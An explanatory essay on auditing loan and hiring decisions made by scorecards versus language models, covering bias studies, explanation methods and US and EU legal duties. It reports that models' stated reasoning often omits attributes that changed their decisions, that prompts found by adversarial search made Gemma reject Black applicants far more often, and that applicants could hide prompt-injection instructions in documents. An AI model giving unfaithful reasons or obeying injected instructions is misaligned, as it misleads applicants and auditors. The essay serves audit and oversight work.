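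Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers signal race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue used to signal race. Results also vary by model. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), adding names to résumés lowered the scores from some models and raised the scores from others. A lender or employer should therefore test its own model, with its own prompt and the kind of records it receives, rather than rely on someone else's audit.

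Even when an audit finds no discrimination, the result applies only to the set-up tested. Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the numbers inside Gemma as it processed each application. They measured how these numbers differed on average between applications with Black and White names, amplified the difference and added it to the numbers for applications with White names that the model had approved. Nearly all the approvals became rejections. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect. This shows that information about race remains inside the model and can affect decisions. It doesn't show that the model discriminates in normal use, because the amplification is artificial.

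A change of prompt could lead the model to use that information. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for prompts that would disadvantage Black applicants without mentioning race. With the most effective prompt, Gemma approved 38% of applications with White names and 10% of those with Black names. An auditor should therefore keep a copy of the prompt she tested and repeat the test whenever the lender changes it. If someone changed a scorecard to disadvantage a group, she could at least read the new line or points.

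### Recovering a language model's weights

A paired test measures the effect of one attribute, while a factorial experiment measures the effects of many at once by scoring profiles with every combination of attribute values. Each attribute is then unrelated to the rest, so its effect is the difference in average score between profiles with and without it.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this for Malt, a European freelance marketplace where they work. They combined 10,800 invented software developers with 16 projects and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to score the match in each of the 172,800 pairs from 0 to 10. They ran every pair three times, for a total of 518,400 scores. These are some of the weights they recovered, compared with a well-matched European man:

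| Difference from the reference candidate | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 |

The effects of the two names are too small to distinguish from zero. The table looks much like a scorecard, and a weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in scores. An employer could read these weights and object to some of them. For example, the model gave lower scores to developers who charged less than the client had offered, apparently because it treated a low price as a sign of inexperience.

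The weights still only approximate the model's scoring. They leave 10% of the variation in scores unexplained. Since the scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4 points, enough to change the order of two similar candidates. Average effects near zero also hid differences in how the model treated each group. A man with an Arabic name lost 0.026 points when everything else matched the job, but lost 0.071 fewer points than a European man for having too little experience.

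The weights also changed with the task. Names mattered more when the model ranked three developers than when it scored them one at a time. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the scoring test for freelance writers of search-optimised web text, women scored lower on average. An employer that tested only scores for developers would have missed both problems. The profiles were also much tidier than real résumés, so the model may weigh the same facts differently in real ones.

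### Checking a hybrid's answers

An auditor checking a hybrid's answers against the record should compare error rates between groups, because a model may read some people's records less accurately than others'.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of language models on mortgage applications, added payments to bank statements and varied only the sender's name. On average, the models classified payments as foreign at a rate 58 percentage points higher for non-English names than for English ones. A system designed for the task reduced the gap to 33 points. If a scorecard used these classifications to take points off for foreign income, every line of it could look reasonable while the errors fell mostly on applicants whose relatives or employers had non-English names.

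The auditor would need to check about 430 answers per group to distinguish an error rate of 5% in one group from 10% in another. This is slow, but it shows which question is at fault, so the lender can rewrite or drop it.

### Whether stated reasons are true

A lender might have a language model explain a complicated model's decisions to make that model easier to audit. In August 2026, Pratama and Tseng checked explanations of this kind in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. They trained a combination of boosted trees and neural networks on 32,581 loan applications. For each decision, they used SHAP and a similar method, LIME, to estimate which inputs had raised or lowered the risk, then had a small language model describe the top four in words.

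In the case they audited, a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the model put the risk of default at 94%. The explanation was fluent but mostly wrong:

| Input | Estimated effect on risk | In the written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loan | Raised it by far the most (+0.33) | Missing |
| Business venture | Lowered it (−0.07) | Raised it |
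| Income | Lowered it (−0.06) | Raised it |
| Age | Lowered it slightly (−0.01) | Raised it |

It was right about the direction of only one input, renting, which had raised the risk. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks that would have caught the errors. The checks test whether an explanation names only inputs that the language model received, gives the right direction for each one and includes the most important one. If the explanation fails, the lender can send a standard template instead.

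One case from a model with 2.7 billion parameters can't show how often explanations fail, and a larger model might have copied the directions correctly. The SHAP and LIME estimates are also uncertain, since the two methods agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but ranked them differently. A written explanation could therefore pass all three checks and still be wrong about the model.

An explanation can also describe the model accurately and still mislead the applicant. Past defaults were one of the strongest inputs in a logistic regression on the same data, but ranked 16th of 17 in the combined model. Pratama and Tseng attribute the low rank to the lender's own loan grade, which already reflects past defaults. An applicant might learn that her grade was poor but not that an old default had lowered it. A scorecard with a line for loan grade would have the same problem, so the auditor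 needs to ask how the lender produced each input.

When a language model makes the decision itself, an auditor has no list of effects to check its reasons against unless someone estimates those effects, as the SHAP study of LendingClub loans did. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes a search that takes fewer resources and looks for influences the model doesn't mention. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might matter. It then writes two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning. The method flags an attribute if it significantly changes the decisions but the model cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

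The researchers tested seven models this way, all from 2025 or earlier, on hiring, loans and university admissions. For loans, five models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without citing sex as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often and cited religion in only 12% of the decisions that changed. In one example, it treated a debt ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as acceptable in the other, though the finances were identical.

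A model that mentions attributes such as race more often is easier to audit but not necessarily fairer. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but in loan decisions it often called such details irrelevant. An auditor would need a paired test to check that claim. The search for hidden biases found 85% of those that researchers had deliberately given a model, and it cannot find an influence that nobody thought to suggest.

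Visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what the most advanced models do, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026).

### Readable but misunderstood

People can read a model and still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Every group saw the same predictions, so only the presentation could affect how people used them.

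People who saw the weights of a two-input model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-input model, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the model's weights could have spotted the reason, yet they corrected the prediction less than participants who couldn't see the weights. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

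The extra detail probably distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, the difference between the groups almost disappeared when a note pointed out unusual apartments. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A lender could likewise use software to flag unusual applications, and could ask loan officers to record their own view before they see the score.

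These participants were members of the public who had a few minutes to price each apartment, whereas an auditor can spend days looking for faults in a rule. The results therefore apply more to the staff who use a scorecard than to the people who audit it. They still suggest that a short list of weights can be hard to use well. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions and made larger errors in their own estimates. Ten yes/no lines may be easier to follow than eight weights, but a lender should test this with its own staff.

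### How applicants can game each system

An applicant who knows the ten-line card knows exactly how to pass. If she has 9 points, she might wait until three months after her last application to gain another point. She could also gain three points by paying off enough debt to bring her ratio below 40%, which would make her a safer borrower. If she paid it off with an undeclared loan from a relative, she would gain the same points without becoming any safer.

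The lender can make gaming harder by using facts that it can verify and that applicants can't easily change. Postcode and university fit that description well, but they are also likely proxies. The lender could instead show the card to auditors but not to applicants, although applicants then couldn't check their own results.

Nobody can look up a language model's rule in the same way, but an applicant can experiment. If the lender uses a public model, she can ask it to score her letter and keep rewriting until the score rises. Small changes may be enough. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a formal tone raised loan approvals by 3.3 percentage points for one Gemma model and 4.4 for another, with no change in the applicant's finances. She could also hide instructions to the model in a document (prompt injection). The lender can prevent most of this by giving the model only verified facts, but this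 excludes the text that was the main reason for using the model.

How easily applicants can game a hybrid depends on its questions. If the question is whether an applicant missed a payment and the lender checks bank records, rewriting a letter won't change the answer. A question such as whether a founder is an expert in her field is much easier to game, because she can describe herself as one.

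## The reasons the law requires

A US lender that refuses someone a loan must give the main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The EU gives people a similar right when a computer's score determines the decision. Both laws require a true account of how the lender reached its decision, but not a readable model. That account is much easier to give for a scorecard than for a language model. Job applicants in the US rarely have such a right, and founders turned down by investors generally have none.

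### Refusal notices in US credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain their refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which contains the details. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A notice of refusal, called an adverse action notice, must either give specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. Saying she didn't reach a qualifying score isn't enough, so a lender couldn't comply by reporting that its language model gave her a score of 0.64.

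The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a main reason, even one with no obvious link to repayment, such as the age of the applicant's car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB thinks listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender that used a credit bureau's score can't just pass on the factors that lowered that score. If it refused the applicant because of missed payments, the notice has to name them.

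The CFPB used to have separate guidance on complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they owed applicants specific reasons even if their algorithms were too complicated for them to identify any. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told them not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

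The duty to give accurate reasons survives the withdrawal of the circulars, which interpreted Regulation B but didn't create that duty. The law firm Venable notes in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) that state regulators, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents. A lender would be unwise to assume that its model's complexity now excuses a vague notice.

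### From lost points to reasons

Suppose the invented applicant with the 45% debt ratio applies to the lender with the ten-line scorecard. The lender approves anyone with at least 10 of the 16 points, and she scores 9. She lost three points for her debt, two for her postcode, one for not owning a home and one for not having a degree from a top-100 university.

The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the main reasons. One compares her with applicants who only just passed:

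shortfall on a line = average points of applicants who just passed − her points

With invented averages for applicants who scored 10 or 11, the calculation looks like this:

| Line | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Postcode | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Home ownership | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| University | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
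| No missed payment | 3 | 2.52 | −0.48 |
| Other five lines | 6 | 4.33 | −1.67 |
| Total | 9 | 10.50 | 1.50 |

Her debt is the main reason and her postcode the second. She lost one point each for home ownership and university, but home ownership ranks higher because half of those who narrowly passed owned a home and only a quarter had such a degree. The lender could list all four reasons without exceeding the CFPB's suggested limit. It couldn't leave out the postcode to avoid awkward questions, so she would also learn from the notice that a possible proxy had counted against her.

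The lender could instead compare her with the average for all applicants. The CFPB also accepts this method, which might change the order. Either way, a clerk can do the arithmetic and anyone can check it. The ranking doesn't show her the easiest way to qualify, since a point from any of the four lines would have been enough, but Regulation B doesn't require it to.

### Reasons for a language model's score

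Suppose another lender gives the same ten facts and the applicant's letter to a language model, which scores her 0.64 against a cut-off of 0.70. If the lender hasn't fitted the model to past loans, Regulation B probably treats it as a "judgmental system", the category for anything other than a statistically derived scoring system. The commentary on judgmental systems refers to what the person making the decision reviewed, so it is hard to apply to a language model. The general requirement that the reasons be accurate still applies.

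The lender can't rely on the model's own stated reasons, so it has to change the facts and score her again. To match the scorecard method, it could run SHAP, filling in each hidden fact from applicants who just passed. With 50 of those applicants and 20 random orders, the ten facts and the letter would require

20 orders × (11 + 1) steps × 50 applicants = 12,000 scores

for a single refusal. The lender could do this only for people who ask for their reasons, but it would then need to be able to run the same version of the model for at least three months after each refusal.

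The lender's explanation would also have to account for chance variation between runs. If the applicant's score averages 0.71 over 100 runs but the run used for the decision gave 0.64, her debt alone doesn't explain the refusal, because another run would probably have approved her. The lender should therefore average several runs when making the decision as well as when explaining it.

The letter's effect on the score is even harder to determine because wording alone can change a model's decision, as Priest found. The lender would need to rewrite the letter with the same facts and score it again. If better grammar raised the applicant's score above 0.70, her grammar was one of the reasons for the denial, and a notice that named only her debt would be misleading.

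Finally, the lender would have to test the whole method. It could first run the method on the ten-line scorecard, where the right answers are known, and check that the results are about 1.80 for debt and 1.10 for postcode. It could then take a few hundred applicants whom the language model refused, change the facts named in their notices, and see whether the model now approves these applicants. Changing facts that the notices didn't name should make much less difference.

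A language model or a fixed template could then put the results into words. Geng and colleagues caution that, without validation and compliance checks, output from methods like SHAP doesn't establish that a notice is legally sufficient.

The CFPB's commentary also requires lenders that combine a scoring system with judgement to take their reasons from the part that the applicant failed. If she passes the scorecard but a reviewer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the review. If her score is borderline and the lender refuses her after a review, they must come from both. By the same logic, a lender that used a language model only for borderline cases would still have to explain the model's part in those refusals.

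In a hybrid where the language model only answers questions, the lender can work out the reasons from the points as before. If the model answered a question wrongly, the notice would describe the scoring accurately but say something false about the applicant. She would at least have a specific claim to dispute, such as a missed payment that never happened.

### Bank guidance on model risk

US bank regulators also issue guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or a bank misuses it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and isn't binding, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

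The guidance doesn't require readable models. Banks normally check whether a model's design makes sense in theory, but for some models they can use measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models instead. A bank could therefore use a boosted model with SHAP, though the guidance also treats complexity as a source of risk.

The three banking agencies' guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover language-model scoring. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on statistical theory. A count of criteria that loan officers wrote themselves would probably be exempt, while a scorecard with weights fitted to past loans might not be. A bank could therefore find more official guidance for its fitted scorecard than for its language model, which is harder to check. The agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for language models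 themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

### Automated scores in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Companies can use such decisions only in certain cases, such as when the person has given explicit consent, and the person can contest the result.

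SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score itself is an automated decision if lenders give it a determining role (CJEU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). An agency therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to lenders. The ruling applies to any type of model, including a simple scorecard.

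In a case about a phone contract, the Court explained what people are entitled to know. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The agency told her little about how it had reached the result and argued that the rest was a trade secret. The full judgment, published by BAILII, records that the information she received suggested her credit standing was very good.

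The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data it used and how. A company must explain even a complicated calculation, and handing over a complex formula or describing every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

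A lender with a readable model still has to explain it in plain language, though a ten-line card needs little explaining. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone to what extent different data would have changed the result. The scorecard lender could tell the applicant that with a debt ratio of 40% or less, she would have scored 12 and been approved.

Explaining what change would have altered a decision suits a language model better than ranking the reasons for it. The lender can change an applicant's debt ratio, run the model 20 times and report the result if the model approves her every time. If it approves her in only 13 of the 20 runs, no simple statement about her debt would be accurate. Even a consistent result applies only to the change tested, and a national court might want to know more about the procedure the lender applied.

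### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Developers will have to document and test these systems, and design them so that users can interpret the results and a person can oversee the system. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026).

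The Act doesn't ban complex models for these uses. Its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it may not cover a scorecard that loan officers wrote by hand, though it may cover one with weights learned from data.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the company that uses the system, not its developer, must provide the explanation, even if a person makes the final decision. That would make the right broader than the GDPR's, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

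It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment didn't postpone it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also exempts most private systems on the market before then, unless their design later changes significantly. A refused applicant would have a stronger case under the GDPR today, provided the score determined the decision.

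### Hiring in the United States

US law generally lets an employer reject an applicant without giving reasons. But if the employer bought a background report on her, it has to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. In 2024, the CFPB said in a circular that hiring scores from outside companies could count as such reports, but it withdrew the circular in May 2025.

Employers do have to avoid discrimination, including disparate impact, which means that a practice shuts out one group disproportionately even if nobody intended it. The usual first measure is

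impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If an employer selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. An employer whose practice has a disparate impact must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose if the applicant shows that a less discriminatory alternative would work and the employer refuses to adopt it.

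A readable rule can help an employer who is sued over a disparity. The people suing normally have to identify the particular practice that caused it, unless the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis. With a scorecard, they would probably have to challenge a specific line, such as the one about universities, and the employer could defend or drop that line. A language model's score is hard to separate into parts, so the employer might have to justify the whole system. But a readable rule also makes it easier for the people suing to find the line at fault.

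In April 2025, a presidential order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order can't repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had already sued Workday after employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* decided whether the software discriminates, but a company that sells scores can no longer assume that only its customers will face such claims.

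Some states and cities have added rules of their own:

- New York City has enforced a law since July 2023 under which employers must have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year, publish the impact ratios and tell applicants about the tool in advance. The law sets no minimum ratio. It covers tools in which a computer helps to choose the inputs or their weights, so a scorecard fitted to data can count, but a checklist with weights chosen by people shouldn't.
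- Illinois has banned employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell applicants when they use AI.
- California has applied its discrimination rules explicitly to automated hiring systems since October 2025. Employers have to keep the relevant records for four years, and courts can consider whether they tested for bias.

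None of these three requires the employer to tell an applicant why it rejected her. A 2024 Colorado law called for a statement of the main reasons when AI contributed to a rejection, but legislators postponed it in 2025, so employers there need to check which rules now apply. Elsewhere in the country, compliance depends more on whether an auditor can measure outcomes than on giving each applicant an explanation.

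### Founders and investors

A founder who asks a US bank for a loan to start a business has nearly the same right to reasons as a consumer. Once her company's revenue exceeds $1 million a year, she still gets written reasons if she asks in writing within 60 days. If she offers a venture capitalist a stake in the company instead, Regulation B doesn't apply, because an ordinary purchase of shares isn't credit. The AI Act doesn't list investing as a high-risk use either.

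Investors still have some legal duties. US civil rights law bans racial discrimination in contracts, and a European founder might have rights under the GDPR if an investor rejected her solely on an automated score. But investors have no general legal duty to explain a rejection. An investor can therefore use the most accurate system available and consider readability only for its own purposes, such as catching errors or letting partners challenge the decision rule. A lender also has to consider how hard it is to produce accurate reasons.

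### Whether tested explanations are enough

On one reading, these duties favour readable models in practice. The scorecard lender can work out its reasons in seconds from the same points that produced the refusal, and a court could check them by hand. A lender with a black box has to defend both the prediction and the method used to explain it. If two explanation methods give different main reasons, the lender has to show which one is right. On this reading, a lender should accept that burden only if the black box predicts noticeably better.

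On the other reading, explanations produced after the fact can meet the same duties if the lender tests them. Regulation B allows any method of choosing reasons that gives results much like those of the CFPB's two example methods. SHAP reproduces the shortfalls in the scorecard table exactly if it fills in hidden facts from applicants who just passed, and the same calculation works for a boosted model. The Court of Justice doesn't require companies to disclose the full algorithm. Supporters can also cite Blattner and colleagues, who found that limiting lenders to simple models may lower accuracy without making lending fairer.

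The second reading better reflects what the law says, and it is reasonable for a boosted model that uses only tabular data. Such a model always gives the same record the same score, and the lender can calculate its SHAP values quickly. Choosing the reasons still involves some judgement, because SHAP has to divide the effect of a combination, such as high debt with a missed payment, between two reasons.

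The argument is much weaker for a language model that reads letters. The lender would have to estimate how much wording and chance affected the score, as well as the facts, and might find that the true reason was one it would be embarrassed to state. The lender could avoid much of this by giving the model only verified facts, but then a model trained on its past loans would probably predict better and be easier to explain.
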